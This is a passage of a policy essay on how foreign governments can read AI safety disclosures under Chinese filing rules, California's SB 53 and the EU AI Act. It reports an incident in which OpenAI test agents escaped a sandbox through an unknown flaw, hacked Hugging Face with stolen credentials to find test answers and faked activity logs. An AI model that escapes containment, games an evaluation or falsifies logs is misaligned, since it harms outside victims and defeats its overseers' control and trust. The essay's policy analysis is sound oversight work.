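Chinese rules cover hacking better than the other severe risks that worry foreign governments. Under measures that the CAC issued in September 2025, most network operators must report a cybersecurity incident above a certain severity to the provincial office within four hours of learning of it, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Operators of critical infrastructure and central state bodies in China have separate arrangements. A Chinese company that discovered an escaped agent in its systems would therefore have to report it very quickly. It is less clear whether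 the agent's developer would have to report it, unless officials treated the escape as an incident on the developer's own network.

In the same month, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. It sorts incidents into four grades and tells providers to report certain serious ones immediately. Mondaq's examples are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks, if they happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users, or could have a bad influence on society.

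If a chatbot gives a strictly forbidden political answer five times in an afternoon, its provider should report that at once. If an agent quietly copies itself out of a test environment and affects no users, the first two reporting triggers don't apply. Officials could still use the third, which is vague enough to cover almost anything, but a company deciding on its own might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

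Draft ethics rules that the industry ministry and other agencies released for comment in August 2025 address loss of control more directly. Under the draft, research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, and on systems for steering public opinion, would need a second, expert review after passing an initial one. This review would take place while a project was still in the laboratory, long before the CAC's tests of public chatbots. Reviewers would look at bias, robustness and log management, and good logs would at least help a developer detect an AI system's escape.

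The amended Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 has an article on AI that stresses ethics, risk monitoring and risk assessment. This gives regulators a legal basis for asking about almost any danger, but it is much less specific than California's definition of catastrophic risk or the EU code's tiers of capability. The main new rules of 2026, in force since July, concern chatbots that imitate human companions. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, also lists an announcement that China's planning agency is speeding up work on a national AI law.

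The filing rules cover help with weapons less clearly. None of the five attachments Bit Wise lists is specifically a test of dangerous capabilities, although the self-assessment could include one. A tester could also ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and a company could add the relevant chemicals to its blocked keywords. But a keyword filter shows little about what a model could do without it, and someone could well remove the filter if the developer lets anyone download the model's weights.

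Chinese researchers and companies know about these risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. It ranks crime, false information and threats to critical systems as more pressing than catastrophic risks, because their harm is already visible and the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its recommendations aren't binding, and it states that it doesn't speak for any country.

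During the 2026 campaign, MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models, according to etnet. This safeguard is relevant to foreign victims of hacking, but it addresses malicious users rather than agents that act on their own.

### What a filing number is worth abroad

A foreign government could take the Chinese system as a sign that officials there have real knowledge of the models. They use a public chatbot before its launch and can keep it offline, and SB 53 gives California's officials neither power. Sheehan and Du argue that even thin filings help the CAC find out what it doesn't know and give it a basis for asking more. The CAC could probably add biosecurity questions to its tests without waiting for the national AI law, since it developed its current procedure before any rule described that procedure. A foreign government that wants Chinese developers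 to test for severe risks would have good reason to try to persuade the CAC.

It is unclear how well the officials understand what companies file. ByteDance employees reportedly had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simple language. That was in the registry's early days, but a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings, and the CAC has since approved more than a thousand further services.

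The less favourable reading is that the CAC may know a great deal about whether chatbots avoid banned topics but much less about the dangers that concern foreign governments. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese chatbot reliably avoids politically banned topics. If 90% of chatbots that do so pass the CAC's tests, and only 10% of the others pass, a filing number should raise the official's estimate to 90%. Suppose the official also thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot would refuse to help with a biological weapon. If 90% of chatbots that would refuse pass the tests, and 80% of those that would help also pass, the filing number should raise that estimate only to about 53%. These percentages are invented, but some gap of this kind seems very likely as long as the testers concentrate on content.

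The less favourable reading seems to me closer to the truth for a government that wants to know about weapons or containment, and the limits on who must file strengthen that reading. Qian notes that the registry excludes company-internal systems, military research and overseas operations. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the CAC would not learn of it from the developer's chatbot filing.

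A missing entry is hard to interpret too, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The developer may be waiting for approval, or it may never have applied because it sells only abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas while they wait for approval. An official in Jakarta could therefore be dealing with a Chinese model that no Chinese regulator has tested, and should ask the developer which version, if any, the CAC has seen.

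## What happened when regulators first tested these disclosures in 2026?

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months and the European Commission was about to gain the power to fine AI developers. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels have since had only partial success in finding out how often such incidents happen.

### How the facts came out

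OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents' only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

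The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 10 August, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told California legislators that three unusual conditions had combined: agents had improvised a way to pass information between separate test runs, one of the models was highly persistent, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

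Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI gave its first account on 21 July. It called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and its findings preliminary, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

More information emerged over the next four months, often from sources other than OpenAI. In the table below, the 20 July entry comes from KQED, the 29 July entry from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), and the late August and September entries from Mission Local.

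| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | An OpenAI model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 29 July | An OpenAI agent had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal | Reuters |
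| Late August | About 700 agents had joined the Hugging Face attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs | OpenAI and outside investigators |
| September | OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California's attorney general |

OpenAI has also acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. A foreign official who read only the 21 July post could easily have taken the attack for a single accident.

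### Did SB 53 require a report?

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt. That leaves the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with each part of that provision and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

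One requirement is that the model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs make this requirement much easier to meet.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's reading that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems too broad. ExploitGym tests hacking in a controlled environment, but Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had designed the test to make agents deceive it or attack a real company.

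Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial loss and was far from causing mass harm. One could reply that hundreds of agents working together against an outside company is just the kind of warning the law should capture, but the wording is loose enough for a company to disagree.

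California's officials sided with the narrow reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before the faked logs became public. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI took no position at the hearing, where Lindsay said he couldn't give a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation.

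The deadline makes this worse. OpenAI knew of its role by 21 July at the latest, so a report would have been due by 5 August, weeks before outsiders could read about the faked logs. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes the duty to report depend on already having the sort of information that incident reports are supposed to produce. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same flaw.

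It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sent the Office a report anyway. KQED noted that the company told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the quoted statement doesn't name those authorities. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI itself revealed it. The attack became public because a victim detected it and OpenAI then chose to explain it, and SB 53 doesn't seem to have contributed.

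Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", though she didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. If the legislators who oversee SB 53 can't tell whether companies comply with it, foreign officials have little basis for assuming that they do.

The companies have shown some interest in a wider law. Anthropic's witness raised the possibility of lowering the threshold at which SB 53 applies. Later in August, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, also says that California should make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. At the federal level, the Trump administration's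 AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, saying it "may have violated State and federal law" and asking it to preserve its records of the attack. In September Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November.

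In its suit, the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

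OpenAI accepts that its models attacked Hugging Face and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test. The California Attorney General alleges in the suit that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak.

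The complaint also says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI's assurances were lies or honest mistakes.

The figure of more than 80 losses of control is not confirmed, because only the state, OpenAI's opponent in court, has published it. But OpenAI very likely did give the state a figure of this kind. The company could easily expose a misquotation, its reply to the press doesn't dispute the number, and it gained nothing from the admission.

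The figure's meaning is less clear. Lindsay had told legislators that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that OpenAI considers whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the term in July because the agents were carrying out an assigned task with the access they had been given. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable. Some may have been, but others could have been as minor as an unauthorised post on GitHub.

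Readers also can't work out a rate from OpenAI's 80 cases, because nobody has said how many test runs the company searched to find them. Nobody has said what period they cover, either. Anthropic said in July how many test runs it had searched, so a reader could work out a rate for its cases.

The complaint also does not say that the number came in an answer to a subpoena. It says the subpoenas produced only public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI could have given the figure in a letter or a meeting. Even so, legal pressure most likely explains why OpenAI disclosed it, because the company had left the total out of its public accounts for months.

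Requests from Congress seem to have achieved less. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office said it was imperative to have a "detailed understanding" of the incident, including any negligence by OpenAI. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records "to little avail".

The state says that OpenAI, even under subpoena, refused to provide details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The few dozen messages would probably not have covered all 80 incidents, even if each had described a different one.

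OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He cited OpenAI's published reports and said it had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. When the October subpoena arrived, he had said the company was notifying affected organisations and reviewing its models' activity more broadly.

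Pusateri has a point that OpenAI was singled out, since Bonta was also examining Anthropic but has sued only OpenAI. But the cases differ, because Anthropic's models hadn't needed to break out of a sandbox, as its witness told legislators. Pusateri also didn't explain in either statement why OpenAI hadn't published the total.

### Why SB 53 is missing from the case

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53 either, and neither of the two claims is based on it. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

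This might mean the state doubted it could win under SB 53. Its own emergency office had said the hack wasn't reportable. The ban on false statements is narrow and doesn't cover anything OpenAI said before the law took effect in January 2026, but the warnings and assurances discussed in the complaint go back years.

The older laws may have been more useful. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas the penalties in SB 53 are fines. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI's two named entities about $400,000 in total. A court could count many more violations if it treated each misleading statement as one, but an order to change its testing would probably still affect OpenAI much more than the fines.

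A foreign government can't infer from the absence of an SB 53 claim that OpenAI complied with the law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies could become an SB 53 case if those policies were part of its published framework. The attorney general's office also says little about its investigations. In February it wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, according to Fortune (2026).

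For now, though, the suit is little evidence of how likely California is to punish a false statement under SB 53. If California wins under the older law, foreign readers will have more reason to believe AI companies' statements about their safety, whether or not a law required those statements. That would strengthen the case for penalising lies much more than the case for making disclosure mandatory.

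### Brussels asks twice

When OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents in July, they already had a duty to report serious incidents but did not yet risk a Commission fine.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission doesn't seem to have published the date, but 24 August is more likely to be right because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the AI Office, and 29 August was a Saturday.

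Mätzler also reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", the term EU law often uses for requests a company may ignore. Article 91 suggests that these companies had to answer, but the title makes that less clear. They did answer, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

The August requests were mostly about procedures. Virkkunen said the Commission had asked the largest companies what measures they had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models already on the market. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got further questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could give it information that companies haven't volunteered.

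On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen explained the reason to journalists in Lisbon a few days later. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission didn't have an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that other companies had had incidents too (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

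None of this proves that OpenAI or Anthropic broke EU law. Some of the cases may not have been serious enough to report, and a developer hasn't missed a deadline if a newspaper discovers an escape first. Virkkunen didn't name the cases the Commission had read about. The hijacked German website could be one, since it happened in May and Reuters made it public in September.

Her remarks are also consistent with companies withholding information, and the Commission can't easily tell whether they are. In an open letter, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come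 first and that a formal investigation was possible.

### What a foreign government can do with a partial count

California and the Commission have different information. California has a total for OpenAI but says it lacks details of most of the cases. The Commission has reports on individual incidents but was still asking for a total in November, ten days before California published one.

This is somewhat encouraging for foreign governments, which can expect a company under investigation to reveal more than it does in its blog posts. The company can still withhold information by redacting documents, arguing about definitions or waiting for a court to order more disclosure.

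Virkkunen's comment about the press suggests a way to estimate how many incidents go unreported, similar to how biologists count the fish in a lake. Suppose a company has reported 30 incidents to the Commission, and journalists and victims independently uncover ten, six of which the company had already reported. If those ten are typical, the company reports about 60% of its incidents and has had about 50 in total.

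The real total would probably be higher. A company is more likely to notice and report an incident that outsiders could discover, so the ten would make its reporting look better than it is. Governments that can't see the Commission's files could make a rougher estimate by comparing a company's public disclosures with the intrusions their own agencies have found.

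## Do legal duties make safety documents vaguer?

After reading California's complaint against OpenAI, lawyers at other AI developers may well want to soften their companies' assurances about secure testing. SB 53 gives large developers a more direct reason to soften their language. They can owe up to $1 million for breaking their own safety frameworks, and a framework full of words like "may", "aim to" and "where appropriate" is very hard to break.

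### The price of a precise promise

Suppose a developer can put either a precise sentence in its framework, "We will search our test logs for escapes every week," or a vague one, "We may review test logs where appropriate." A careful company expects to miss one weekly search a year, and a careless company expects to miss 20. If the state punishes 30% of missed searches with the maximum fine of $1 million, the precise sentence costs the careful company $300,000 a year on average and the careless one $6 million, while the vague sentence costs either company almost nothing.

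Their wording then depends on how much readers reward precision. If the precise sentence earns a company trust worth $1 million a year, only the careful company will use it, and the fine will have made the wording a costly signal. If it earns only $100,000, both companies will choose the vague sentence, and a foreign government won't be able to tell them apart.

Without the law, both companies could promise weekly searches without risking a penalty, and the careless one could skip them. Readers therefore lose less information than it seems when a company changes "we will" to "we may", because some of the old promises were unreliable. But even an unenforceable promise gives outsiders something to check the company's conduct against.

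### Vague before the law

Companies were already writing vague safety frameworks when nobody could fine them for breaking one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

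Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have been far more specific by using practices that others had already adopted.

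These scores measure what companies promised, so a company with good safeguards and a short document would score badly. The standard was also deliberately high, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. But these caveats do not easily explain the low scores for precision. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept, and most used language that left them discretion over when to pause development.

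Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were rating them, and both became vaguer on several points:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, telling law enforcement about an incident | Would notify them "immediately" | "May notify" them |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | No commitment |
| Google DeepMind, updating the case that a model is safe | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
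| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

Both revisions came out in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The companies may have been preparing for that law, or for the EU's code of practice, which appeared that July. But xAI also had a commercial reason to avoid precise commitments, apart from any risk of a fine. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which it released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

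Anthropic published versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy before and after SB 53 took effect. The later version dropped the promise to pause, but the law doesn't seem to be the reason.

### What "in conjunction with" meant

OpenAI's wording is a better test, because within weeks of SB 53 taking effect the company had to explain what one of its earlier promises meant.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) lists what the company will do when a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity. One item requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model acts against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In a neighbouring column on the risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy,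 the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model to pass all three of the company's tests for High cyber capability. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), passing the tests didn't prove that the model had reached that level, but OpenAI treated it as High because the company couldn't rule that out.

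In the same document, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a High model required the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

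OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Its spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. A California Assembly committee analysis lists Encode among the bill's sponsors, so it was not a neutral reader.

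The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the condition about autonomy appears where OpenAI describes a risk, not where it lists what it will do. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd. Another table in the framework lists a misalignment report as the response when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capabilities. An outside commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. So at least one attentive reader found the wording unclear long before OpenAI had a legal reason to call it unclear.

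The system card made OpenAI's position harder to defend. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, so it was relying on a condition it couldn't measure well. It also wrote that it monitored internal models after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project was right about what the framework required, much of the evidence against OpenAI came from what the company itself had published.

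No public finding or penalty seems to have followed. OpenAI's disclosure was useful to foreign governments, which learned that the company's internal monitoring couldn't stop a model while it was acting. Five months later, agents running inside OpenAI broke out of a sandbox. But a cautious lawyer could conclude from the dispute that OpenAI should have attached more conditions to its 2025 promise and left the candid sentences out of its 2026 system card.

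### A second document for the regulators

A company can also hedge by moving its legal commitments into a separate document. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework*, online by the end of May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

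| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Response to the most dangerous level of hacking ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
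| Manipulation of human behaviour | Not a tracked category | Covered, but the approach "remains exploratory" |

The two documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the older one plainly requires development to stop. The newer one allows a model to be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. Because OpenAI judges what is acceptable, a regulator would have more trouble proving that the company had broken the newer rule.

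OpenAI wrote the two documents for different purposes, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how the law changed the wording. The newer document also covers more subjects and includes disasters that are less extreme, so the law probably added something. OpenAI says that the two documents "together" describe its practices, which might let a prosecutor use the older one too. The company's reported replies to the Midas Project didn't argue that the Preparedness Framework was outside SB 53.

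Anthropic also has a separate framework for SB 53, but Stelling and colleagues rated its voluntary policy instead because that was "more comprehensive".

So far, the law seems to have affected where companies put their promises more than how vaguely they write them. A foreign official who reads only the legal document may miss the most specific commitments, while one who reads only the voluntary document may overestimate what California can enforce. Promises that appear in both documents are the safest to rely on.

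A developer can also change its voluntary document just when the promises in it start to matter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may be keeping its promise, since the framework required it to stop until it had specified better safeguards. A government could find out by checking whether the new version still requires a halt.

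### Twenty years of risk warnings

American securities law has a much longer record of mandatory warnings. A company's annual report includes a section on risk factors, the things that could damage its business. A 1995 law gave companies an incentive to publish such warnings by offering them some protection from private lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong, provided the forecasts came with meaningful cautions. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission made the risk factors section compulsory in annual reports.

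*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) compared these warnings before and after they became mandatory. While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and used more readable language than other companies. The gap narrowed after the mandate because companies at lower risk of being sued improved their warnings. Warnings from high-risk companies were also more informative about how risky those companies were, but only while disclosure was voluntary.

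Fear of lawsuits led those companies to disclose more detail because a good warning protected them. A detailed promise under SB 53 offers no similar protection and only gives the state more to enforce. The securities evidence therefore suggests that companies write more when it reduces their liability and less when it increases it, not that legal risk always produces vague documents.

Mandates may still make documents worse over time. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, used software to sort the text of American annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. The reports became longer, more repetitive, less specific and harder to read, and they contained more boilerplate. New requirements from regulators and accounting bodies explained most of the extra length, and three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of it. Business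 and accounting also changed generally over this period, so the study can't show that rules caused all of the vagueness. But AI companies' documents could easily change in the same way, with each year's framework copied from the last.

Boilerplate matters because investors use the specific warnings it replaces. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how often companies' risk sections mentioned particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. A foreign ministry could apply the same measure to safety frameworks, but it would need to check that the details concerned safety, because a framework can name many committees without including any information about AI models escaping control.

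### Training data in summary

California's AB 2013 shows that a company can fill in every required field and still disclose little. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data sets, their approximate volume, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or text made by other AI systems.

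Under AB 2013, a company can state that its training data includes personal information without saying whose. As Shen and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to know whether a developer used a particular document needs at least a way to search the data, and the law doesn't require one. Questioning the model is no substitute, because a model can memorize a text without repeating it.

Developers also have reasons to write as little as the law permits. A guide to AB 2013 on Mondaq warns that a company that admits using copyrighted material could alert the copyright owners and weaken its defence in court. The guide advises developers to keep full internal records and to prepare public versions that limit the risk to trade secrets. It also says nobody yet knows how much detail the law requires. A foreign government that wants to know whether a developer used its citizens' medical records would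 learn more from the internal records than from the public version.

xAI sued to overturn the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It argues that the state is taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and enforcing rules too vague to follow. Mondaq described the case as being in its early stages. Filing a suit doesn't by itself suspend a law, so xAI still had to publish a summary unless a court intervened.

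The forced-speech argument matters most for safety disclosure. If a court accepted it for training data, developers might try it against SB 53, which also makes companies publish information they would rather withhold. The vagueness argument is easier to sympathize with, because a company that can't tell how much detail a law requires may disclose the least it can defend.

### The companies that disclosed least

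Supporters of mandates can accept all this and still argue that a vague document is better than none. A foreign government can compare even a poor framework with what the company later does. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not. Nelson and Pritchard's results also support the argument, since the companies that had written the weakest warnings improved them.

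Graham argues in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that disclosure laws often start weak and take decades to work. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 didn't at first standardize company reports, and they left out banks and railways. Investors found the data useful, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on it, and Congress tightened the rules after successive crises. On this view, the thin safety documents of 2026 are an early stage of disclosure that could improve over time.

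That history is encouraging, but it depended on investors who read the reports and could sell their shares. Foreign governments can't put the same pressure on AI developers unless they have a market to offer, and they may not have decades to wait.

It also matters which companies improve. Suppose a mandate pushed all 12 companies in the SaferAI ratings to the median score of 18%. The average would fall only from about 19% to 18%, but Anthropic would lose 16 points and OpenAI 15, and they build some of the most capable models. Cohere would gain ten points, which would be much less useful to a government worried about escaped agents. The ratings don't show that this has happened, but a government should judge a mandate mainly by its effect on the developers whose failures could hurt it most. The lowest scorers may not be large developers under SB 53.

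### Drafting that leaves less room to hedge

Required fields stop companies from skipping a subject. The Assembly committee's amendments to SB 53, for example, added capability thresholds to what developers had to include. But a company can fill a required field without saying much. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI gives fairly specific tiers for hacking, but its entry on manipulation mostly explains that the company is still working on tiers. It is better to require information that a company can't supply by describing its approach, such as the date and result of its last test.

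Hedging is easier to see when companies state their thresholds as numbers. A company can set its own threshold too high, but readers can at least notice when the number changes. Google DeepMind's phrase "historical rates" gives readers almost nothing to dispute, unlike its original example of doubling the rate of AI research. A law could require companies to keep each old figure beside the new one and explain the change.

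A template could ask every developer how many test runs it searched for escapes, how many escapes it found and who checked the results. Anthropic could have completed such a form in July 2026 with 141,006 runs and six break-ins. Counts of past events also carry less legal risk than promises, which a company can make sincerely and then break because its tests or models have changed. Prosecutors and victims can still use the counts in a lawsuit, so companies will not volunteer everything, but they can't answer a request for a number with a phrase like "where appropriate".

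Forecasts need different treatment. Under the EU code, companies are asked when they expect to build a model more dangerous than any they have now. If a company honestly answers "in about a year" and is punished because it took only four months, it will give a vaguer answer next time, such as "in the future". A regulator could adapt the American protection for forecasts, but companies shouldn't get it just for including standard warnings that the future is uncertain. The regulator could limit protection to honest forecasts that give a range of dates and the main reason they might be wrong.

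Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that report their own broken promises. In the weekly log search example, suppose the state waived the fine for any missed search that a company announced publicly within a week. The careful company could then afford to publish the precise sentence even if the trust it earned was worth only $100,000. The careless company could afford to publish it too, but would have to announce 20 missed searches a year to avoid the fines.

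## How much of this information reaches foreign governments?

A precise incident count is useful only to a government that can see it. Some of what developers disclose is public, some stays with the regulator that received it, and some important facts never reach a regulator.

### Public documents with gaps

SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer doesn't need prior approval, but according to the California Legislature's text, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

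A good description of a redaction can itself be informative. If a company writes that it removed two pages of hacking test results for public safety, an official in Ottawa knows that the results exist and can ask for them. The official wouldn't know what to ask for if the company wrote only "removed for security reasons". The rule that companies must keep the unredacted information for five years mostly helps California, which could demand it in an investigation. SB 53 gives foreign governments no such right.

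### What the regulator keeps

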